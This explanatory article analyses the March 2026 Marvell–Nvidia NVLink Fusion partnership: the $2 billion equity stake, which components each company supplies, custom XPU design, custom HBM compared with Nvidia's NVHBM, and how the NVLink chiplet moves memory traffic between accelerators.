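# What Marvell and Nvidia each contribute to NVLink Fusion systems under their March 2026 partnership

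## What did the two companies agree in March 2026?

Nvidia and Marvell Technology, two American companies whose chips are used in AI data centres, announced a partnership on 31 March 2026 based on NVLink Fusion. Nvidia also invested $2 billion in Marvell that day. NVLink Fusion is Nvidia's programme for connecting other companies' processors to its rack design and to NVLink, its proprietary high-speed link. A customer can fill a rack with custom accelerators and get much of the surrounding equipment from Nvidia. The industry calls this a semi-custom system. Nvidia is the leading maker of graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the world's AI computing. Marvell makes processors for optical networks and storage hardware, and one of its business units helps other companies develop chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in Marvell as part of new interconnect partnership*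 (2026).

### Why AI systems need many linked accelerators

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it acquires in training. The hardware has to read them from memory and multiply with them each time the model produces a word. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes for the parameters alone. A leading accelerator has roughly 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs four of them just to hold its parameters. The working data for thousands of simultaneous conversations takes up a good deal more memory. Running the model quickly takes even more chips, because eight chips that each read an eighth of the parameters finish sooner than one chip that reads them all.

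Splitting a model this way forces the chips to exchange intermediate results. One common method, tensor parallelism, divides each layer's parameters among the chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's output, and the chips must combine these parts before starting the next layer. A big model may have a hundred layers, so this exchange happens a hundred times or more for every word, and the processors sit idle while the data travel. Many recent models create additional traffic by routing each word to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, which are usually spread over different chips.

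Data centres use two kinds of network. A scale-up network lets the accelerators in one rack or group read and write each other's memory directly. Nvidia's scale-up network, NVLink, joins 72 accelerators in its current rack. A scale-out network joins the racks into a cluster, usually over Ethernet or InfiniBand. Servers send data across it as messages through a network card and a chain of switches, which is slower but connects many thousands of machines.

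Marvell (2025) says an NVLink Fusion connection can carry up to 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. A fast network card of 800 gigabits per second carries 0.2 terabytes per second on the same count, a ninth as much. Operators therefore try to keep the constant exchanges between slices of a layer inside the scale-up network and use the scale-out network for jobs that can tolerate delay. In training, for instance, many groups of accelerators can each hold a copy of the model, work through different data, and average their corrections once per step. Marvell (2026) used the same terms when announcing its exhibits for that year's AI Infra Summit, sorting its products into scale-up, scale-out and "scale-across", the usual term for links between separate data centres.

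A scale-up network can also connect XPUs, which are AI accelerators other than GPUs, usually designed for one customer's workloads. Google's TPU is the best-known example. A GPU has to suit thousands of buyers and many kinds of program, but a cloud company that runs a few kinds of model at enormous volume can leave out circuits it does not need, choose its own balance of memory and arithmetic, and avoid paying a GPU vendor's margin on every chip. The design work costs a great deal up front, so orders come mainly from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. Matt Murphy, Marvell's chief executive, wrote in the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) that custom silicon had grown from effectively zero to about 25 per cent of data-centre revenue within a few years. Data-centre revenue passed $6 billion in the financial year to January 2026, which puts the custom business at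 around $1.5 billion.

A company with a custom accelerator still needs a scale-up network, host processors, network cards, switches and a rack that can power and cool all of it, and Nvidia already sells a working set. Reuters, in *Nvidia bets $2 billion on Marvell as rising AI adoption fuels competition* (2026), described the deal as an effort to make Marvell's custom chips easier to use with Nvidia's networking gear and central processors, at a time when some companies are choosing custom chips over Nvidia's expensive ones. Under this plan, a customer that stops buying Nvidia's GPUs can still buy much of the rest of the rack from Nvidia.

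### Who provides what

The companies state what each will provide in one sentence of their joint press release, which Marvell (2026) attached to a regulatory filing the same day. The sentence begins "Marvell will provide custom XPUs and NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking" and then lists what Nvidia will provide.

| Part | Supplier | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Custom XPU | Marvell | Does the AI calculations, on a chip made for one customer |
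| NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking | Marvell | Carries data between accelerators in the same rack or group |
| NVLink interconnect | Nvidia | Gives accelerators fast, direct access to each other's memory |
| Vera CPU | Nvidia | Runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators |
| ConnectX NIC (network interface card) | Nvidia | Connects a server to the scale-out network |
| BlueField DPU (data processing unit) | Nvidia | Takes over networking, storage and security work from the server |
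| Spectrum-X switch | Nvidia | Directs Ethernet traffic between servers and racks |
| "Rack-scale AI compute" | Nvidia | Brings the parts together as one machine, on the likeliest reading |

The division of work between the companies is unclear in places. Both are listed as contributing to the scale-up network, but they don't explain in the release where Nvidia's NVLink ends and Marvell's "compatible" networking begins. They also don't define "rack-scale AI compute", which could mean the rack as a mechanical and electrical system or Nvidia's own racks of GPUs standing beside the custom ones. They introduce Nvidia's share with the word "including", so that list is open-ended. It doesn't include any named software products or the chiplet (a small piece of silicon inside the XPU's package) that connects a custom chip to NVLink.

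The release also refers to "customers developing custom XPUs", so the customer develops the chip that Marvell is said to "provide". How much of the design comes from each varies by project, and the announcement doesn't specify it.

The sentence about supplying parts uses the word "will", which Marvell's legal notice at the foot of the release lists among the words that mark a forward-looking statement, an expectation that "may not materialize". Marvell also lists the relationship between the two companies as a risk, and Nvidia adds that features, pricing, availability and specifications can change without notice. Such notices are routine and do not suggest that either company doubts the plan. But the sentence records only an intention to supply parts, and the only completed event in the release is Nvidia's investment.

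The companies promise full compatibility with Nvidia's systems, so that custom XPUs can work alongside Nvidia's GPUs, its LPUs (processors specialised for running language models), and its networking and storage platforms. They do not report a test of any such combination. They also leave out four facts that a buyer or a competitor would want first:

- which customer has ordered a system,
- which XPU will go into it,
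- what it will cost,
- when anyone will deliver it.

Two other parts of the agreement have little to do with the rack. The companies will collaborate on silicon photonics, which moves data as light instead of electrical signals. They also plan to equip telecom networks with Nvidia's Aerial AI-RAN, a platform that runs AI and the radio side of 5G and 6G on shared hardware.

### What the later filings add

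Marvell's subsequent filings provide few of the missing details. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice of significant events it filed on the day of the announcement, Marvell identifies only one contract with Nvidia, a Securities Purchase Agreement for the sale of stock. Marvell attached the terms of the new shares and the press release, but no supply or development agreement. Such an agreement may well exist, since companies often keep commercial contracts private, but outsiders can't check its terms.

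Marvell filed its description of the share sale but "furnished" the press release, which exempts the release from liability under Section 18 of the US Securities Exchange Act. Other rules against misleading investors still apply to the release, but the terms of the investment are more reliably documented than the list of parts.

Six weeks later, in a letter in the proxy statement of 13 May, Murphy presented the partnership to stockholders as an example of the company's progress. He wrote that Marvell is connecting its custom silicon and networking to Nvidia's ecosystem so that customers can build mixed systems. The letter restates the press release in general terms and again names no customer or product. Marvell's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to 2 May, lists Nvidia in the notes on equity as the buyer of the new stock. The note on commitments lists $709.3 million of future payments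 to unnamed vendors for technology services and licences. The accounts do not show whether Nvidia is one of those vendors or whether any of the money relates to NVLink.

Marvell has named Google as a large custom-chip customer, though for different work. According to a company disclosure that Benzinga (2026) reproduced, the two signed a commercial agreement on 29 July covering inference accelerators, network and storage controllers, and other chips that attach to Google's TPU ecosystem. Google received a warrant to buy up to about 59 million Marvell shares at $206.58 each. The disclosure gives a buyer, a contract date and a list of chip types, which makes it far more specific than anything Marvell has disclosed about NVLink Fusion. The agreement is not an NVLink Fusion order, because the chips belong to Google's own system. It is evidence that Marvell's custom business has important customers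 outside Nvidia's programme.

### The $2 billion investment

According to Marvell's March filing, Nvidia paid $2 billion in cash for 2,000,000 shares of a new Series A convertible preferred stock, each with a stated value of $1,000. Nvidia can convert them into at most 21,778,000 common shares, at an initial price of about $91.84 each. Marvell's *Form 10-K* (2026) puts the common stock outstanding on 4 March at 874.3 million shares, so full conversion would give Nvidia about 2.4 per cent of the enlarged total. Unlike much preferred stock, the series carries no fixed dividend or prior claim on assets. Its holders receive the same dividends as common stockholders, share equally with them if the company winds up, and cannot demand their money back. They vote with common stockholders as if their shares were already converted, except in the election of directors, and Marvell cannot worsen the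 terms of the series without their consent. Conversion has to wait for any review period that US antitrust law requires. The sale could close on the day the parties signed it, probably because the shares carry no vote on directors and the pre-merger notification rules apply to securities that do. Marvell reported that Nvidia had converted none of the shares by 2 May.

So the stake is small and economically close to ordinary equity. It gives Nvidia no say in who sits on Marvell's board, and the published terms do not tie the money to NVLink Fusion, a volume of chips or a development schedule. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA invests 2B in Marvell to extend NVLink Fusion AI ecosystem* lists the purchase beside Nvidia's other strategic investments, including one in the optical-component maker Coherent in the same month. Nvidia had also invested in the laser maker Lumentum, which Marvell agreed in November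 2026 to buy for $115 billion in stock (Dina 2026, *Marvell Lumentum acquisition*). If that purchase closes, the new shares will dilute Nvidia's 2.4 per cent stake, although Nvidia would receive Marvell stock in exchange for any Lumentum shares it still held.

### How the agreement extends the offer of May 2025

Marvell had been part of NVLink Fusion since Nvidia introduced the programme in May 2025. On 18 May, it announced that it would offer the technology to customers of its custom chips. Marvell would build the customer's XPU from its existing design blocks and packaging methods, and NVLink Fusion would give that chip access to Nvidia's scale-up link, rack architecture, software and wider network. Ten months before the 2026 partnership, Marvell was therefore already offering its central idea, a Marvell-built accelerator inside an Nvidia-style rack, although it named no customer then either.

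Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Makes Equity Investment In Marvell Technology, Deepens NVLink Fusion Partnership* quotes the JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur, who called the new deal "a material escalation" of a collaboration that had been limited in scope. Sur pointed to the equity investment, the extension into silicon photonics and AI-RAN, and the companies' specification of Nvidia's part of the technology. The investment and wider scope are new, but the 2026 list of Nvidia's contributions mostly puts product names to what Marvell had already described in 2025 as rack-scale systems and an "end-to-end networking platform". Customers do not have to take every item on the list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia invests 2 billion in Marvell to deepen NVLink Fusion partnership*, the programme requires at least one Nvidia product per system, whether a CPU, a GPU or a switch.

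The larger change to the rack is in what Marvell contributes. In 2025 it offered custom silicon that could connect to Nvidia's scale-up network. Under the 2026 partnership, it is also due to provide networking for the scale-up network itself, which Nvidia had until then presented as its own contribution.

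## What does Marvell supply when it supplies a custom XPU?

For a custom XPU, Marvell typically takes the customer's design for the calculating part of the chip, adds its own circuits, works out the physical layout and delivers tested chips in volume. A foundry makes the silicon, and a memory company makes the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sit beside the processor. Marvell's contracts range from complete XPUs to input/output chiplets that go inside a larger XPU package, according to Zacks, an investment research firm.

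### From a customer's architecture to a finished chip

The customer's engineers first measure how their models use arithmetic, memory and communication. They then choose how many multiplying circuits the chip needs, which number formats those circuits handle, and how much memory to put on the chip and beside it. Next, they write the chip's logic in a hardware language, specifying what every circuit does on each tick of the clock. This description is called register-transfer level (RTL) code. They spend months simulating it because mistakes cost far more to fix once the chip has been made.

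Software can turn RTL into logic gates more or less automatically. The circuits that move data on and off the chip are harder to design, because they must recover bits from a signal that the wire has weakened and smeared. Specialists design these circuits largely by hand and redo much of the work for each new manufacturing process. Few cloud companies have a team that can do this, so most license the circuits from Marvell or a competitor such as Broadcom.

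Marvell's engineers then combine the customer's logic with these blocks and produce a layout, using software to place billions of transistors and route the wires between them. They revise the layout many times, moving blocks that run too hot or sit so far apart that signals arrive late. Chip-printing machines can expose only about 850 square millimetres at once. Large accelerators need more silicon than that, so designers often split an XPU into several dies and join them inside one package.

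The finished layout goes to a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan for the most advanced chips. The foundry makes masks, which are stencils for the chip's layers. A set costs tens of millions of dollars for the newest processes. The first wafers take several months to produce. Fixing a serious fault requires new masks and another wait, so suppliers advertise "first-pass silicon", a chip that works from the first set. Marvell makes this claim for its advanced designs, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Cantor Fitzgerald Global Technology Conference summary*.

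Next, an assembly company or the foundry itself packages the chip by mounting the dies on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, and placing the HBM stacks around them. In an NVLink Fusion system, Nvidia's connecting chiplet goes into the same package. Technicians test the dies while they are still on the wafer, because a bad die can waste everything else in the package, including the HBM. Marvell estimates in *How do you get more data to the processor faster?* that HBM can account for 40 per cent of an XPU's cost. After assembly, the technicians test the whole package, and the customer's engineers run their own software on the first samples.

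Foundry wafers, advanced packaging and HBM are all scarce, so volume production requires reserving capacity long in advance. On its earnings call of 27 August 2026, Marvell attributed a slight fall in quarterly operating cash flow mainly to higher prepayments to suppliers for capacity (Benzinga, *Transcript*, 2026). A customer that buys finished chips from Marvell is paying partly for Marvell to secure this capacity.

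### Who owns the design

Marvell does not publish its custom-chip contracts. The table shows how the industry usually divides the work when a supplier delivers finished chips, though individual contracts differ from this.

| Part of the project | Who usually does it | Who usually owns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and accelerator logic | Customer | Customer |
| SerDes, die-to-die links and other reusable blocks | Marvell or another licensor | The licensor, which permits their use in this chip |
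| Physical layout | Marvell, with the customer's engineers | Depends on the contract |
| Wafers | Foundry | Marvell buys them; the foundry keeps its process technology |
| HBM stacks | Memory maker | Marvell or the customer buys them |
| Assembly and test | Foundry or assembly company, under Marvell's direction | Marvell, until it sells the chips |

The supplier usually owns the blocks, so a customer that changes suppliers can keep its architecture but has to replace the SerDes and other licensed circuits and redo the layout around the replacements. Some large customers avoid part of this by dealing with the foundry themselves and hiring a company like Marvell only for particular pieces. They save the supplier's margin on every chip but take on the risk of low yields and late deliveries.

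Marvell's margins are consistent with selling finished chips. A company that only licensed designs would keep most of its revenue as gross profit, while one that resells wafers and packaging pays much of it to suppliers. In August, Marvell forecast that its adjusted gross margin would fall from 58.9 per cent to between 57.5 and 58.5 per cent, citing growing custom sales as a cause. The effect cannot be very large, because by December the company expected 59 to 60 per cent for the following quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *Marvell Technology Reports Q3 2027 Financial Results* (2026).

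### The circuits and packaging Marvell brings

When it joined NVLink Fusion, Marvell (2025) listed what it could put into a customer's chip: electrical and optical SerDes, die-to-die links, advanced packaging, silicon photonics, co-packaged copper, custom HBM, the networks that connect the parts of a chip, and interfaces such as PCIe Gen 7. It gave no performance figures for these. Some figures have appeared elsewhere, but rarely with the test conditions.

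A SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) converts the many slow streams of data inside a chip into a few very fast ones that can travel along a wire, and converts them back at the other end. *AI architectures advance as Marvell powers data centers* (Mark Albertson, 2026) calls the SerDes a cornerstone of Marvell's platform. Zacks lists Marvell versions at 112 gigabits per second for very short and for long distances, together with PCIe Gen 6, on 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. An NVLink Fusion connection carries 900 gigabytes (7,200 gigabits) per second in each direction. At 112 gigabits per second per lane, that would take about 64 lanes each way before any allowance for error correction, and doubling the lane speed would halve the number. Marvell has since demonstrated a SerDes for PCIe 8.0, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Corporate presentation summary* (2026). PCIe 8.0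 has four times the lane speed of Gen 6.

Die-to-die links do a similar job over a few millimetres, joining the pieces of an XPU that designers have split up. They are usually compared by bandwidth density, the data rate per millimetre of die edge. Zacks reports that Marvell's newest link has more than three times the density of UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), the open standard for such links, and that it cuts die area "to 15%", presumably 15 per cent of what a conventional link occupies. Both figures are promotional and were published through an investor feed. UCIe comes in several speeds, so the factor of three depends on which one Marvell used for comparison.

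Marvell's packaging work includes putting optical parts next to the processor (co-packaged optics). Marvell bought Celestial AI, a developer of optical links for chips, in February 2026. Converge Digest reports that Celestial's links can start from the middle of a die, leaving more of the edge free for HBM. Ordinary electrical links have to share that edge with memory.

Marvell has to rebuild most of these blocks for every process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Will Chu, who runs Marvell's custom-chip unit, told SiliconANGLE's video programme that the company decided around 2018 or 2019 to skip 7 nanometres and go straight to 5. It then moved on to 3 nanometres, 2 nanometres and 14 angstroms (1.4 nanometres), he said. These names no longer measure any part of a transistor. Current XPU production is at 3 nanometres. Marvell had 2-nanometre designs under way in December 2025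 and expected volume production of them to start in its 2028 financial year, according to Futurum's *Marvell Q3 FY 2026 Posts Record Revenue, Higher Data Center Outlook* (2025). That year begins in February 2027, so 14-angstrom XPUs are probably some years away.

### What Marvell has built before

The best evidence that Marvell can deliver an XPU is a 3-nanometre programme for a large cloud company. Futurum reports that by December 2025 Marvell had secured purchase orders for it through the following financial year and expected a smooth move to the next generation. Customers place such orders when they have seen working chips or are very confident of getting them. Marvell expected its second major XPU customer to contribute mainly in the 2028 financial year, so in late 2025 its high-volume XPU experience still came largely from one programme.

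According to Futurum, Marvell did not name that customer. Marvell has a multi-year partnership with Amazon Web Services that includes custom silicon and a warrant tied to revenue milestones, according to Quartr's summary of the Cantor Fitzgerald conference. A short market report, *Marvell surges over 5% as Google explores co-developing AI memory*, names both Amazon and Microsoft as custom-chip clients.

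Most of Marvell's custom projects are for chips that work alongside an XPU. Marvell counted 18 active projects, of which 12 were for the four largest cloud companies. Three of those 12 were XPUs, and the other nine were controllers, co-processors, signal repeaters and similar parts, which Marvell calls XPU attach. Work on these chips is relevant experience for designing accelerators because both can use the same SerDes and foundry process, but XPU attach chips are usually smaller and may need no HBM.

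The Google agreement of July 2026 mostly follows this pattern. Tech Wire Asia's *Google expands Marvell partnership for custom AI chips* (2026) puts the revenue tied to it at up to $120 billion. Matt Murphy told analysts in August that the associated warrant covers programmes already under way as well as new and possible future design wins, so the total includes work that nobody has ordered yet. The semiconductor journalist Mark LaPedus wrote that the agreement may include a language processing unit for Google, which would be a far larger job than a controller.

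### How Marvell customises memory

Memory takes up a large part of any XPU. An HBM stack consists of several DRAM chips on top of a base die, a layer of logic that manages the stack and connects it to the processor. The memory controller sets the order of reads and writes and when the DRAM refreshes its contents. The physical interface, or PHY, sends and receives the electrical signals. In the standard arrangement, the controller is on the XPU die, and the XPU die and base die each have a PHY.

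According to Marvell, the standard HBM4 interface has 32 channels of 64 bits, or 2,048 data lines for each stack. A chip with eight stacks has more than 16,000. The lines can run only a few millimetres, so every stack has to sit against the edge of the processor, which chip designers call the beachfront, and takes up part of its length. Marvell estimates that HBM can take up 25 per cent of the available space inside an XPU.

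Marvell announced its alternative in December 2024. Marvell replaces the wide interface with a narrower, faster one, sending the data serially between the compute die and the base die. If each line carries four times as much data, for instance, a quarter as many lines will do. The smaller interface leaves room on the base die for support logic that would otherwise take up space on the XPU. Marvell claims three gains over standard HBM:

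- up to 25 per cent of the silicon area becomes available for computing or other features,
- up to 33 per cent more stacks fit around the processor, for example eight where there had been six,
- the interface uses up to 70 per cent less power.

Marvell gives the figure as "up to 70%" in its press release and "over 70%" in its blog post, where it adds that the gains depend on the XPU's design. A customer probably cannot get all of the gains in full, since extra stacks need interfaces that use up some of the area saved. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* noted at the time that Marvell had not disclosed any details of the design. Marvell lists the three main HBM makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, as partners in its *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*.

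Marvell's offer appeals to customers because it can fit the memory to one chip. Futurum's *Marvell HBM Compute Architecture Ready to Transform Cloud AI Acceleration* explains that designers can adjust bandwidth, delay and configuration to suit a particular processor. In one of Marvell's examples, a cloud company that wants small inference servers in crowded city districts could use the saved area to shrink the compute die, cutting cost and power. In another, a company training very large models could keep the die large and fit more memory interfaces along its edge.

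### Nvidia's version, NVHBM

In August 2026 Nvidia added its own custom memory, NVHBM, to NVLink Fusion. The basic idea is close to Marvell's. Nvidia puts a memory controller of its own design in the base die of the HBM stack instead of on the XPU, and connects the stack to the XPU through a narrower custom interface. It plans one standard version, based on the technology it will use in its future GPUs, that several memory makers will sell. Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs the Trainium accelerators, will be the first to work with NVHBM.

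Nvidia promises that NVHBM will offer up to 30 per cent more bandwidth per stack and 15 per cent lower HBM power than standard HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4. The extra bandwidth helps mainly when a model is producing text. Suppose an XPU has to read 288 gigabytes of parameters for each word. At 20 terabytes per second, this takes 14.4 milliseconds, and with 30 per cent more bandwidth it takes 11.1. A job limited by arithmetic speed would gain nothing.

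The figures for area are less consistent. In its technical post, Nvidia twice states that NVHBM allows up to 25 per cent more compute die area, but elsewhere promises up to 30 per cent more silicon on the main die. It also mentions up to 80 per cent more usable silicon "across the entire layout", without defining the layout or reconciling this with the smaller figures. The August announcement has only the 25 per cent figure, which is the safer one to use.

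Nvidia also says that NVHBM shrinks the PHY and its supporting circuits by up to 67 per cent. A rough calculation shows that, for this saving alone to let the rest of the die grow by 25 per cent, the memory interface must originally have filled about 27 per cent of the die. Growth of 30 per cent would require about 31 per cent. Only a chip with a great deal of HBM devotes that much of its area to memory interfaces, so an XPU with less HBM would gain less.

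Nvidia claims a 30 per cent end-to-end performance increase per XPU from "compounding" the gains in bandwidth, area and power. The gains do not multiply, because faster memory and extra arithmetic circuits speed up different parts of a job. A program that spent half its time on each part would run about 27 per cent faster with 30 per cent more bandwidth and 25 per cent more arithmetic circuits, before any use of the saved power. Nvidia's total is therefore plausible for work limited almost entirely by memory. Nvidia names no model, chip or test behind the figure, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* repeats the company's component figures without adding measurements.

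Moving the controller also has drawbacks. It gives off heat underneath the DRAM, which loses its contents faster when hot and so needs refreshing more often. A base die containing a controller needs a more advanced manufacturing process than a simple base die. Nvidia doesn't give temperatures or prices, or say whether "HBM power" includes the controller, which used to draw its power on the XPU side.

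### Where the 15,000 extra XPUs come from

Nvidia claims the power saving could allow up to 15,000 more XPUs in a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses 2,000-watt XPUs. It does not show the calculation, but one can work backwards from the result.

If XPUs use all of the site's power, it can run 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 500,000 of them. Another 15,000 would need 15,000 × 2,000 W = 30 megawatts. To free that power, each of the original 500,000 chips must save 30,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 60 watts. The new chips would also use the more efficient memory, so the exact saving needed is about 58 watts per chip.

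Nvidia puts the saving at 15 per cent of HBM power. A saving of 60 watts would therefore mean that HBM draws about 400 of the XPU's 2,000 watts, or a fifth. That share is believable, since Marvell cites estimates that memory of all kinds uses 25 to 40 per cent of data-centre power.

A real site also has to power CPUs, switches and cooling. If only 60 per cent of the electricity reached the XPUs, there would be 300,000 of them, and each would have to save 100 watts to make room for another 15,000. HBM would then have to draw about 667 watts, a third of the chip's total. Nvidia more likely left the other equipment out of its calculation. In that case, the number of extra chips would fall in proportion to the number of XPUs, to about 9,000 in this example. The gain is 3 per cent with or without the other equipment, which is useful in a data centre that cannot get more electricity but small compared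 with the promised improvement in bandwidth.

### Does NVHBM take work away from Marvell?

Marvell had been offering custom HBM for more than a year and a half when Nvidia announced NVHBM, and the two designs overlap heavily. Both shrink the interface and move logic into the base die, and both companies promise up to 25 per cent more room for computing. A customer needs only one of the two designs for a given memory stack.

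*NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Stella Weng, 2026), an analysis for the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, describes NVHBM as a managed form of the custom HBM that already existed. In Weng's view, Nvidia is extending its competitive advantage from GPUs into the memory of custom chips, and is trying to define how those chips connect to memory and to the scale-up network. On this reading, Nvidia would take over work that Marvell could otherwise have sold as part of an XPU, including designing the controller and the custom interface and arranging validation with the memory makers. The customer would also depend on Nvidia for another part of the chip, though it may have commissioned the chip to reduce that dependence.

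On the other reading, NVHBM is a component that Marvell can build around. Somebody still has to fit the matching interface onto the XPU, lay out the compute die again, and get the whole package through testing and into production. Filling the freed area with new logic also takes more physical design. Nvidia includes ASIC designers, which develop custom chips for other companies, among the partners available to NVLink Fusion customers, and it offers NVHBM without saying that customers must use it. Ready-made memory could help Marvell by removing a slow and risky step from its projects.

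If a customer chooses NVHBM, Nvidia supplies the controller and Marvell has one less block to sell. Marvell can still do the rest of the XPU work, which is the larger part of the job. Marvell's own design also keeps an advantage for unusual chips. Nvidia is standardising NVHBM so that customers can buy it from several suppliers with little extra engineering, which leaves less room for the kind of tailoring Marvell described for its small city servers.

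Marvell also has other buyers for its memory expertise. Its agreement with Google includes memory interface controllers and near-memory computing, which places some processing close to the stored data. In his prepared remarks on the August call, Murphy presented these products as confirmation of Marvell's position in memory technology but did not mention NVHBM. Nvidia's two posts about NVHBM do not mention Marvell either. Amazon, the first company to work with NVHBM, also buys custom chips from Marvell, so its future accelerators may be the first to show how Marvell and Nvidia divide the memory work.

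## How does NVLink connect custom XPUs to one another?

The XPU that Marvell and its customer build contains a small piece of Nvidia silicon, the NVLink Fusion chiplet. It sits beside the compute die and carries all the XPU's NVLink traffic. A program on one XPU can use the chiplet to read or write the memory of any other XPU in the rack by address, without any software on the other XPU having to respond.

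### Where Nvidia's silicon begins

According to the slides for Nvidia's August 2025 talk *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, the chiplet contains everything specific to NVLink, so the compute die needs only a standard interface. The two dies connect through a UCIe port. UCIe defines the wires between them and a reliable way to send packets over a few millimetres, but not what the packets mean. For that, Nvidia uses a protocol it describes as "CHI-like".

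CHI (Coherent Hub Interface) is Arm's protocol for traffic inside a chip. When a processor core needs data, it sends a read message with an address and a tag. The unit responsible for that address returns the data with the same tag, so the core can have many reads open at once and match each reply to its request even if the replies arrive out of order. CHI has similar messages for writes, atomic operations, and keeping cached copies of the same data consistent. Arm also publishes a version for links between chips, CHI C2C, and Nvidia uses its method of packing messages for the UCIe link. In the chiplet, a circuit that Nvidia calls a shim converts each message to NVLink.

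Designers who already use Arm's on-chip protocols should find most of this familiar. They will still have some work to do, because Nvidia has changed the protocol to suit NVLink, and the slides do not list the changes.

Nvidia presents UCIe as an advantage for customers because it is an open standard that they can also use for other chiplets. A customer that later gave up NVLink could keep the port and fit a different chiplet, but the replacement would have to handle the same CHI-like messages unless the customer changed the logic behind the port.

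Marvell's work on this connection ends at the port. Marvell can supply the UCIe circuits on the compute die and the on-chip network that leads to them, but its own die-to-die link does not work with a chiplet built for UCIe. Nvidia also supplies the SerDes for NVLink, so Marvell's SerDes would serve the XPU's other connections.

The port has to be wide to carry NVLink's full bandwidth. With the current sixth generation of NVLink, an XPU can send and receive 1,800 gigabytes per second in each direction at once. A UCIe block for advanced packaging has 64 lanes each way and carries 256 gigabytes per second each way when every lane runs at 32 gigabits per second. The compute die therefore needs eight of these blocks along its edge, or four if the lanes run at 64 gigabits per second, which the newest version of UCIe allows.

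### One memory read, step by step

Suppose a program on XPU A needs 128 bytes stored in XPU B's memory. Nvidia's fabric-management software has already divided the addresses among the XPUs and set the routes between them.

1. A processing element, one of the calculating units on A's compute die, issues a load for the address. A's on-chip network delivers the request to the UCIe port, because the address lies outside A's own memory.
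2. The port sends the request to the chiplet as a CHI-like packet.
3. The shim converts it to an NVLink read request, and the chiplet assigns it to one of its links.
4. A SerDes sends the request along a copper cable to an NVLink Switch chip.
5. The switch looks up the destination and sends the request out through the port that leads to B.
6. B's chiplet converts the request back and passes it over UCIe to B's compute die, where the memory controller fetches the 128 bytes from HBM or a cache.
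7. The data return to A through the same stages in reverse, and A's on-chip network delivers them to the processing element that issued the load.

The round trip crosses a cable four times, passes through a switch twice and crosses a UCIe link four times. B's processing elements are not involved and can keep calculating.

Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every Microsecond Matters*, timed the NVLink part of such a trip on a GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-GPU rack with fifth-generation NVLink. They passed a single value back and forth between two GPUs and subtracted the time each GPU spent reaching its own cache. One write took 0.792 microseconds to arrive. A read has to go out and come back, so it probably takes about 1.6 microseconds plus the memory access. Most of the authors work for Nvidia, but they published their code and described the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

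All else being equal, a custom XPU will be somewhat slower than this, because its traffic has to cross UCIe and be translated between protocols, while Nvidia's GPUs have NVLink built in. Nvidia promises low overhead for the chiplet but gives no figure. If each crossing took 20 nanoseconds, including the translation, the four crossings in a read would add 80 nanoseconds, or about 5 per cent.

### Loads, stores and atomic operations

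A load copies data from another XPU's memory, and a store writes data into it. Stores are faster because the data travel only one way. The sender can start other work as soon as it issues the store, and the receiver finds the data by checking its own memory. Shen and colleagues therefore built their fastest routines from stores, with each GPU pushing its results to the others before they are needed.

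Loads can still use the full bandwidth if the XPU keeps enough of them in progress at once. A processing element that waited for each 128-byte load before issuing the next would receive 128 bytes every 1.6 microseconds, or 80 megabytes per second. To use the full 900 gigabytes per second of a fifth-generation connection, the XPU needs about 1.4 megabytes of requests in progress, or about 11,000 loads. At sixth-generation speed it needs twice as many, unless the delay also falls.

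Atomic operations prevent errors when several XPUs change the same value. Suppose a counter stands at 10 and two XPUs each have to add 1. With ordinary loads and stores, both may read 10 and write back 11, so one addition is lost. With an atomic add, each XPU sends "add 1" to the memory that contains the counter. The hardware there completes one addition before it starts the next, so the counter reaches 12.

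Shen and colleagues used this to add up GPUs' partial results faster. GPUs normally wait at a barrier, a point in the program that all of them must reach before any can continue, and each barrier took more than a microsecond. In one of the new routines, every 128-byte block of the result contains a small counter. Each GPU adds its numbers to the block and 1 to the counter in a single atomic operation. Once the counter equals the number of GPUs, the total is complete, so the GPUs don't need a barrier. The order of the additions varies between runs, so rounding can make the results differ slightly.

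Nvidia offers atomic operations to custom XPUs too, but doesn't specify whether they include additions to a whole 128-byte block. A designer would need to know this to copy the routine. The authors' other techniques need only fast remote stores and a way to control their order, which they say any suitable accelerator could provide.

### DMA engines or processing elements

Nvidia lets an XPU's designers decide which of the chip's circuits can reach other XPUs' memory. They can limit access to DMA (direct memory access) engines, which copy blocks of data while the processing elements do other work. A program specifies the source, destination and length of each copy. Or they can connect the processing elements directly, so that an ordinary instruction in the middle of a calculation can read or write remote memory.

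The better choice depends largely on the size of the transfers. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the size for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips. Each layer usually needs two all-reduces, which add up the chips' partial results and give every chip the total. At two bytes per number, an all-reduce for one new word of one conversation involves 2 × *h* bytes, where *h* is the width of the model. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has a width of 8,192, that is 16 kilobytes. When the model reads a 4,096-word prompt, it processes all the words together, so the same operation involves 64 megabytes.

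At 900 gigabytes per second, 16 kilobytes take about 0.02 microseconds to send and 64 megabytes take about 75 microseconds. If setting up a DMA transfer took even one microsecond, the setup would take about fifty times as long as sending the small message, but it would add little to the total time for the large one.

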